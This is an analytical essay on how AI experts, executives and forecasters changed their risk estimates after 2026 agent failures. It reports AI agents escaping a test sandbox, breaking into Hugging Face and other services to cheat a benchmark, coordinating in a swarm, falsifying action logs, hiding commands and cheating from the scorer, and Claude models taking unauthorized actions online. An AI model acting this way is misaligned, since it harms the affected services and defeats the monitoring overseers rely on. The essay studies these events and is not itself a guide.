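Someone who loses a folder, restores it and moves on has little reason to write about it publicly. Suppose 1,000 people lose data to an agent, and 100 of them change their minds about AI. If 20% of those 100 write about it publicly, but only 1% of the other 900 do, there would be 20 posts from people who changed their minds and 9 from people who didn't. Readers would see a change of mind in 69% of the posts, even though only 10% of the people who lost data changed their minds.

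Stories also spread because they are ironic or dramatic. Yue had a modest following until the loss made her, as Fortune put it, the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and her job title was much of the reason. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Landymore mentions an OpenAI researcher who claimed to have lost $450,000 when an OpenClaw agent gave its cryptocurrency tokens to a stranger who begged for money. People repeat such stories because they are absurd, and they rarely include what the owner believed before or afterwards.

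Over a longer period, selection can bias the stories in the opposite direction. Someone who gives up agents after a disaster soon has nothing new to write about them, while Lemkin has published several articles about his successes with them. Stories from people still talking about agents a year later would therefore make recovery look more common than it is.

Incident records have the same problem, because they also depend on someone making a failure public. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, added Yue's case as *Incident 1542* in June 2026, about four months after it happened. An entry like this records what went wrong, but not how the person's beliefs changed.

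The people who do speak also have reputations and businesses to protect. Lemkin has presented his work at Replit and appeared on stage with its chief executive. Crane had to reassure car rental companies whose reservations had vanished, and blaming his suppliers may have helped. Admitting a rookie mistake gave Yue a disarming answer to critics who asked how a safety expert could let this happen. Shambaugh was defending his name against a false article. They may have been sincere, but each had a reason to choose one true explanation over another.

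Companies that host databases could survey a more representative group. Railway and Replit can presumably tell which customers have restored data after an agent deleted it, so they could ask all of them what they had changed and how likely they thought another loss was. If they also asked new customers the same questions before anything went wrong, they could compare each person's estimates before and after a failure, including those of people who never told anyone about it.

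## How did researchers and executives respond when their own companies' agents misbehaved?

Yue, Lemkin, Crane and Shambaugh each faced a different agent and a different failure, so their reactions may have differed only because the failures did. In July 2026, a single failure affected both people close to it and people far from it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the benchmark. They also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

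Commentators soon called the break-in a warning shot, meaning a limited AI failure taken as evidence that a much larger one is possible. Astral Codex Ten criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for instead treating the limited damage as reassuring.

### Delangue, whose company the agents attacked

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was the most directly affected. He called for radical transparency about the incident and for $100 million to "help the Hugging Face community build powerful cyber defenses."

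His company also drew a lesson about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face said it had first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified its defensive work as an attack and blocked its requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer traces the alliance to frustration over this episode.

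Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it benefits when people use them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the closed models refused, but objects to commentary Delangue shared that praised the Chinese model's "heroic stand." Alexander says the agents achieved all their goals and left, and the model only helped analyze the records afterwards. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives Hugging Face more credit, reporting that the company detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

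The lesson Delangue drew may still be right, since a defender whose tools refuse to work has good reason to want different ones. But it supported what his company already stood for, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind. He told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring." If the break-in happened mainly because OpenAI neglected something basic, it is stronger evidence about OpenAI than about agents in general.

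### Altman, whose company ran the agents

In 2023, Altman dismissed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause." Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, describes his statements after the break-in as a reversal. That overstates the change, as his statements over time suggest:

| Date | Altman's position |
|---|---|
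| 2023 | The pause letter lacks technical nuance |
| June 8, 2026 | The world should be able to slow frontier development "when needed" |
| Late July 2026 | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" |
| September 2026 | Rapid progress, rather than one incident, calls for caution |

The June statement comes from *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published about six weeks before it disclosed the break-in. In it, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown. Altman had also voiced worries publicly for years. In July 2025, he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*).

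Altman's emotional reaction was new in July 2026, as was his suggestion that his own industry might need to slow down soon. On the podcast where he said he had felt the incident "very viscerally," he also called it "extremely sci-fi," then warned against people who use fear of AI to concentrate power. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the Hugging Face hack is a reminder* reports that he later presented the break-in as a reason not to leave AI in the hands of a few companies. He and Pachocki had already argued in June for spreading power widely, so Altman, like Delangue, took the incident as support for something he already believed.

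OpenAI's conduct changed more than his arguments did. For two weeks, the company halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. When it announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. New safeguards increased the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%. Staff must now stop a run if they cannot dismiss a monitoring alarm within 30 minutes.

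Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. But the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." It had also rated its model Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required it to pause development at that level. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack. So the company might have paused some work that summer even without the break-in.

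By September, Altman himself was giving the incident less weight. He told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that he would not treat it as "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto." He said caution was warranted because models were improving so fast and becoming superhuman in many ways. In the same interview, he said things had "gone quite well so far" and that he expected progress on safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he also attacked "doomerism," which he said some people used to gain power or control.

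Altman also told Time that OpenAI had slowed down because of a collection of research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment," according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*. Misalignment means a system's goals or behavior differ from what its developers intended. By this account, he was responding more to a body of research than to a single failure.

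Perhaps the shock faded, as it did for the companies near hurricanes. Perhaps the break-in led OpenAI to examine its other models more closely, which then led to the research observations. Or Altman may have preferred to describe the slowdown as a considered decision rather than a response to a failure. His statements are consistent with all three explanations and did not include a new risk estimate.

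### Brockman's two interviews

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was about as close to the incident as Altman but reacted differently in public. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he told journalists that it was "indicative of just the moment that we're in." He said it also showed how good the company's models were at cybersecurity, and that defenders should have access to them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's announcement had ended with a pitch for a program to give defenders access. Brockman said the company took the incident "very seriously" but, according to Fortune (2026), dodged questions about it because the investigation was ongoing.

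Before co-founding OpenAI in 2015, Brockman ran a weekly reading group at the payments company Stripe on AI safety and the technology's long-term future, he said in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before Astra's announcement in September. Stratechery's interviewer told him that OpenAI had not seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity before the break-in.

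Brockman replied that the agents had been in a sandbox, and that early in 2026 some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a more secure one because they expected models with strong hacking skills. He also acknowledged "a cultural change in a lot of ways." OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. He said safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development, but that OpenAI had always believed in advancing them together with capability.

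Someone who expected powerful hacking agents, and had colleagues preparing for them, had little reason to raise his estimate that they would appear. But he could have learned that his company was less ready than he thought. OpenAI's leaders moved a quarter of the production engineers, which suggests that they concluded something like that, whatever Brockman thought about larger risks.

### Cotra, who studied the records

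Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, was one of three outside investigators who spent six days examining OpenAI's records. Two were from METR and one was from the research group Redwood Research. Cotra lost nothing in the attack and had no part in running the agents. She had worked on AI safety for more than eight years and studies how people could lose control of advanced AI, so readers might expect her to have learned little from the incident.

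But she was wrong about much of it at first. She assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several others. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Cotra was also wrong in thinking that the agents wanted the benchmark's answers. They had already worked those out, and most of the attackers wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could hide their cheating, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Some agents gave up their own chances on the test to help the group. Others tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained disguised commands, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

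Cotra wrote that the attack felt to her like "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was comparing the agents' cooperation, ambition and deception with earlier, smaller cases of cheating, and judging how far they had gone toward a takeover, not how probable one was. The closest she came to a risk estimate was writing that within six months, around the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would "likely" be capable of keeping copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. This is a forecast of the agents' capabilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are to do this. She also wrote that she "continued" to expect rapid progress, so she already expected it before the investigation.

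In an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she said the attack might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get." The agents made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. She expects future agents to pay more attention to human observers, so a worse incident might leave less evidence.

Cotra's case is better than the others for separating the effect of information from the effect of loss. She had read about the attack before she studied it, and the records changed her picture of it. Emotion may also have played a part, since she called reading the agents' messages "eerie." She works for METR, which was recruiting people for such investigations and hoped to offer them more widely, so it has an interest in showing that they matter. She could not read everything herself, and the investigators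 relied on an OpenAI model to analyze thousands of pages. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

She opposed ending cybersecurity tests, because companies would then know less about what their models can do. OpenAI had locked away the model involved, but she thought researchers should be able to study it under tight security.

### A reader who felt it "in my bones"

The person who reported the largest change had only read about the attack. They posted *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The writer works for an AI safety organization and had followed the arguments for years without finding the extreme ones convincing. They had mocked the idea that an AI might try to escape during a laboratory evaluation. Their p(doom) had been between 5% and 15%, which they said was based on "vibes."

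After the attack, the writer described serious loss of control as the default path unless society responds. They said "the vividness of this incident" had removed "a kind of protective emotional buffer." Research on availability and fear would predict roughly this response, except that the writer learned of the incident from reports.

They also gave reasons besides vividness, including some information that was new, at least to them. They said the agents' behavior had made them doubt that companies had aligned their models in any deep way. They were amazed at how little OpenAI seemed to know about its own agents, and they now took seriously the possibility that extremely dangerous AI could arrive within six months to two years.

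The writer gave no new p(doom). They thought society would probably leave the default path and the city below their plane window would probably still be there in fifty years, so their estimate was presumably still under 50%. If it had started at 10%, a rise to 20% would imply a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and a rise to 45% would imply one of about 7.4. Either rise would fit the post, so we can't tell even from this unusually frank account how much the writer's estimate changed.

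### Did closeness matter?

Their public statements suggest that people closer to the failure tended to change their minds less. Delangue, who was closest, and Altman both used the attack to support positions they already held. Brockman presented OpenAI's new priorities as something it had always believed in. Cotra revised her understanding of what agents do, and the forum writer, who was furthest from the failure, abandoned a view they had defended.

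They also differed in more than distance. The writer had dismissed the kind of event that then happened and so had the most to revise, while Cotra and her colleagues had expected something like it. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, told her that people in her field had seemed "sort of calm" because the attack was partly "priced into your world model," while he and others were shocked. The writer also had no company to protect and could admit to having been wrong.

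The investigators had published their 91-page report by the time the post appeared, so readers who weren't involved could know far more about the agents than the public had known in July. They were still learning about the failure secondhand, but a detailed investigation can provide much of the information that firsthand experience does.

People's closeness to the failures predicted what they did better than it predicted what they said they believed. OpenAI paused training and reassigned engineers, while the forum writer could do little more than post about the problem. This difference mostly reflects who had the power to act, since an outsider who shared Altman's opinions could not have paused a training run.

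### New information, publicity or permission

People can change what they say after a failure because they learned something, because it helps their reputation, or because they can finally say what they already thought.

Cotra's account is the best evidence for the first explanation, because she described specific beliefs that she had corrected because of the records. New details also affected people who had already reacted to the first announcement. In July, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had signed a letter about slowing AI development. After the investigation came out, he called the attack a "wakeup call," particularly because the agents had cooperated so well. Clark did not say that he had raised his estimate of any risk, but he was responding to a fact that OpenAI had not disclosed at first.

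The role of publicity is harder to assess. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the break-in to advertise its models' skills, but Forlini found no evidence of this and noted reports that the company's safety teams were alarmed. Alexander thinks the training pause counts against the theory, because a company would not invent an incident that disrupted its own work. He says he would change his mind if it turned out that OpenAI had needed the pause for another reason.

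Executives can still describe a real incident in whatever way suits them, however. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to ThePrint, Altman admitted that the company "fell behind where we wanted to be" in part of its research. A company that has fallen behind may lose less from an industry-wide slowdown than one that is ahead. Critics also suspect that the leading laboratories support regulation because it would burden smaller competitors.

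This explanation fits almost anything. It could explain why Altman said he felt the incident viscerally, which makes him sound responsible, and also why OpenAI said its safeguards were not a direct reaction, which makes the company sound prepared. Costly actions are more informative than either statement. An extra 20% of computing is expensive, but it shows only that OpenAI thought the safeguards were worth the money.

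The third explanation doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose 200 employees at a laboratory already think the world should prepare for a slowdown, but only 10 say so publicly. If the company's chief scientist then signs a letter saying the same thing and 100 of the 200 sign it too, public support grows tenfold.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier," possibly in response. The number of signatories later approached 1,400. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

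The signatories included Pachocki, Clark, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Summer Yue, who had lost control of an agent in her inbox five months earlier. Altman did not sign, but OpenAI endorsed the letter, and he said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The timing suggests that the break-in helped prompt the letter, and Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, directly linked employees' concern to it. But the letter does not mention the incident. It focuses on the risk that AI will soon automate AI research and that progress will then outrun human control. On June 4, Anthropic had called for a mechanism to coordinate a pause, and four days later Altman and Pachocki had backed slowing development "when needed." David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan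 that for many people the cause was probably "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to."

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes eight signatories from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most write about competition, the speed of progress or the need to prepare. Only one, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, mentions "recent events," saying they had shown that alignment needs more resources than viemccoy had thought. The signatories may not have named everything that influenced them, but their statements do not suggest that a single incident changed their minds.

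Mowshowitz also reproduces a count of signatures by employer from the evening the letter appeared, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Employer | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, yet Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign. A failure at one's own company therefore cannot be the main reason for the differences between employers. It could have had some effect, since a larger share of employees signed at OpenAI than at Google. But Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, so a fair test would require knowing how many employees of each company would have signed in June.

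There are also signs that permission from leaders affected whether employees voiced support for a slowdown. A July 28 copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous, so some employees evidently still saw a risk in giving their names. Alexander argues that everyone at these companies learned from the letter that their leaders approved of supporting a slowdown. If he is right, more people should have found it easier to voice support, whether or not their estimates of the danger had changed.

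A signature is also weak evidence of the signatory's risk estimate, because people with very different estimates could sign the same sentence. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from models hacking companies to machines replacing humanity.

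The letter did lead one forecaster to publish new probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent pessimist who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had earlier estimated how likely the world was to follow each of several plans for handling very powerful AI. On the day the letter came out, he shifted his estimates towards the safer plans. He said he was responding largely to that day's news, but also to other evidence from the previous two months. Alexander calculated that the changes raised Kokotajlo's implied chance of human survival by a few percentage points. Kokotajlo became slightly more optimistic within about a week of learning about the most alarming agent failure to date, because the reaction to the danger was better than he had expected.

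### Anthropic's own incidents

Two days after the letter, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and that a mistake in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

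Anthropic first attributed the behavior largely to the faulty setup. Its later assessment also found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they would take harmful actions to complete a task, which Anthropic called "recklessness." This matters for risk estimates because recklessness could also appear in other settings, while a faulty setup is evidence about one test. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation.

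By then, Anthropic had paused some training and moved staff to security work. Those staff had to meet set standards before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that however severe the company's own incidents were, it should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us." He was proposing to treat a reported failure like a firsthand one, which is consistent with Bayes' rule when the information is the same and the two companies' systems are similar.

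Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took measures such as pausing some training and releasing models to selected partners first, but that neither stopped developing models.

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's response came from its own failures. The company disclosed its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so its leaders were probably reacting to both. Anthropic might have taken some of the measures because of OpenAI's failure alone, as Perez's remark suggests. In June, before either company disclosed these incidents, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism.

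## How far do arguments and research findings move the same experts?

To tell whether failures like these have an extra effect on experts' estimates, we need to know how much those estimates change when experts haven't seen an agent fail. Studies of forecasters suggest that arguments alone change estimates very little. But in November 2026, a research finding led several prominent experts to revise their forecasts within days.

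### A tournament of persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone and in teams, and could win prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. For distant dates, the institute therefore also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who predicted this well. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI alone:

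| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces the population to below 5,000 | 3% | 0.38% |

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much during months of paid argument. Afterward, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

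The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

A follow-up survey suggests that a change in the world could move participants further than the arguments had. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor fully, by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people in the tournament. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. These changes correspond to rough likelihood ratios of about 4.5 and 3.1. The ratios are rough because the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question did not specify a cause.

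By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly.

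These scores cannot show which group was right about extinction. But people who expected slow progress in 2022 have since had a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. Their answers to the follow-up survey imply that this should have raised their estimates of extinction risk.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament was a weak test of argument because many participants might have been new to the case for AI risk, and they had only a couple of months to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller project on AI alone.

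One study recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and talking with the other side, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, participants could summarize their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed.

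The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Debate explains only part of the five-point fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Kokotajlo became slightly more hopeful for a similar reason when the "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out.

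The two sides seemed to start from different assumptions. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

### What the skeptics said would move them

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and that would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

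A shift of a few percentage points can be a large change in a small probability, so it isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. The researchers give an example of a skeptic whose estimate is 1% and who thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be alarming. An alarming answer would raise the estimate to 3.37%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. The skeptic would have treated the answer as strong evidence but would still be more than 20 points below someone at 25%.

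In the same example, a reassuring answer would lower the skeptic's estimate to 0.41%. The two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average 1%, as they must if the skeptic is consistent. Someone who plans to become more worried if a warning appears should therefore become a little less worried each year without one.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment research. Skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and about demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. They said that theory had not persuaded them but that real demonstrations confirming it would.

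The skeptics' reason for responding to failures differs from the ones psychologists have studied. In 2023, with no recent disaster in mind, they decided that a demonstration should count for more than an argument. A skeptic who raised their estimate sharply after the Hugging Face break-in might be doing what they had said they would do, not being swayed by a vivid story.

The break-in resembles the demonstrations they had in mind, but it doesn't clearly settle the METR question. After studying the attack, Cotra still forecast that agents would be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running, rather than treating that ability as established. The institute could learn a great deal by asking the same 22 people its original questions again.

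Participants also said they would find it highly informative to learn whether people in their own group had changed their minds. They may have wanted to agree with their friends, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would see such a change as a sign that surprising new information had come out.

### An evening at Harvard

Argument seems to have changed views much faster in a March 2026 study. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience then asked questions.

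Attendees estimated, before and after the event, the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median rose 20 points by moving up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

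The result also depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

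Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the sample is too small to show that the talk made experts less worried. But people with more exposure tended to change their answers less, which is consistent with Bayes' rule if they had already taken the arguments into account.

The study's participants were self-selected, which limits how far its findings apply to experts in general. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate on arrival was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. People who find the subject compelling may also be easier to persuade.

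About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If unimpressed listeners were more likely to skip the second, the increase would look larger than it was. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

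Some of the best-known changes of view happened well before agents were breaking into companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Chatbots had impressed him, but he also had a theoretical reason, which was that many copies of a digital model can share what each one learns, while brains cannot.

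Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and wrote that summer that he now expected human-level AI within about 5 to 20 years rather than decades or centuries. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he still emphasized capability trends, especially the progress of models that reason before they answer.

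Both had used or studied systems that worked better than they expected. This is a kind of personal experience, but of success rather than failure, and neither of them cited an accident. Bengio has also said that thinking about his grandson's future affected him, so strong feelings about AI risk don't require experience of a failure.

Both had known for years that some colleagues worried about superintelligence. They first came to think it might arrive sooner than they had expected, and arguments they had once treated as remote then became urgent to them.

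The break-in does not seem to have changed Hinton's estimate much. He had already given a range of 10–20%, and in September 2026 he called a 10% risk of extinction "not unreasonable" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But he was commenting on somebody else's estimate, so this is weak evidence about his own.

### Christiano in September and November

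Paul Christiano's estimates come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because he gave probabilities for similar outcomes about two months apart. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His main reasons were the recent growth in AI's capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He added that recent incidents suggested that agents undermining human control was more than a theoretical possibility.

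In November, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." A move to 10% from his earlier estimate of 4% for catastrophic loss of control implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The true change could be smaller or larger, since his wording is loose and takeover may not mean exactly the same thing as catastrophic loss of control.

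His figures for takeover within three years are harder to compare. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called it "something like a coin flip" in a Toronto lecture that month, but he was assuming that development would continue as fast as possible, while his 15% estimate had allowed for a slowdown.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to two interim developments: hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and a METR finding about Anthropic. He also mentioned that unskilled intruders had recently got into both companies' systems, mainly to argue that the companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft.

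So the increase in his one-year estimate seems to come more from evidence about capabilities than from a new failure. The incidents may still have made him respond more strongly to that evidence, since an expert who has just seen agents attack other companies has more reason to fear a sudden jump in what agents can do.

The argument was not new to Christiano. In February 2023, he gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano's scenario is remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016.

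Some of Christiano's increase may be risk that he had previously expected later. If an expert always thought there was a 20% chance of takeover after superintelligence arrives, learning that it could arrive next year would raise their estimate of the risk for next year without changing the 20%.

### A measurement that moved forecasters in days

The METR finding that Christiano cited came from an investigation inside Anthropic, published on November 5. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. The investigation drew on much more than one striking event, though it was not a controlled trial.

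Cotra, who had not worked on the report, explained its implications the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reacted almost as quickly. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI systems able to replace a company's entire human research staff would exist before 2029. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and all their coauthors thought such systems would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) called the measured acceleration "very unexpected."

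A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were re-evaluating their forecasts because of the report. Some were also reacting to each other. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that recent events had already made him expect dramatic change sooner, and that Christiano's interview added "further fuel." Häggström gave weight to Christiano's expertise, much as participants in the 2023 project had said they would respond to their peers. But if Christiano relied on the METR report, an expert who has read it should not count Christiano's change of mind as fully separate evidence.

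These are mostly forecasts of when AI will reach a certain level of ability, not risk estimates. Experts can also dispute a measurement, just as they can dispute what a failure means. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. He calculates that benchmark extrapolations put the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times what OpenAI's data suggest and 41 times what Google's suggest.

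Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil debated the matter in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, but had not settled it by the end of the month. Patel had expected them to disagree more sharply and found that they agreed on a lot. Still, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 AI would rapidly improve until it surpassed every human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

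### Amodei's six-week delay

Training decisions can also change without a new failure. On November 30, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents." Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard it better against theft.

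This costly precaution seems to have been partly a response to a failure, although that isn't apparent from the precaution alone. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "two things have convinced me" of the need to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought could have caused catastrophic damage if the agents had been more capable and no better aligned.

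His denial in November therefore rules out a new incident as the trigger, but the July incident could still have had an influence. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to assure investors that the delay did not conceal an accident.

The same essay explains why his support for slowing down need not mean that his risk estimate rose by much. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act as coherent agents or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. By 2026, he thought they could learn a great deal from current models, which made a slowdown more useful to him regardless of his risk estimate.

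In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

### Does systematic evidence move experts less?

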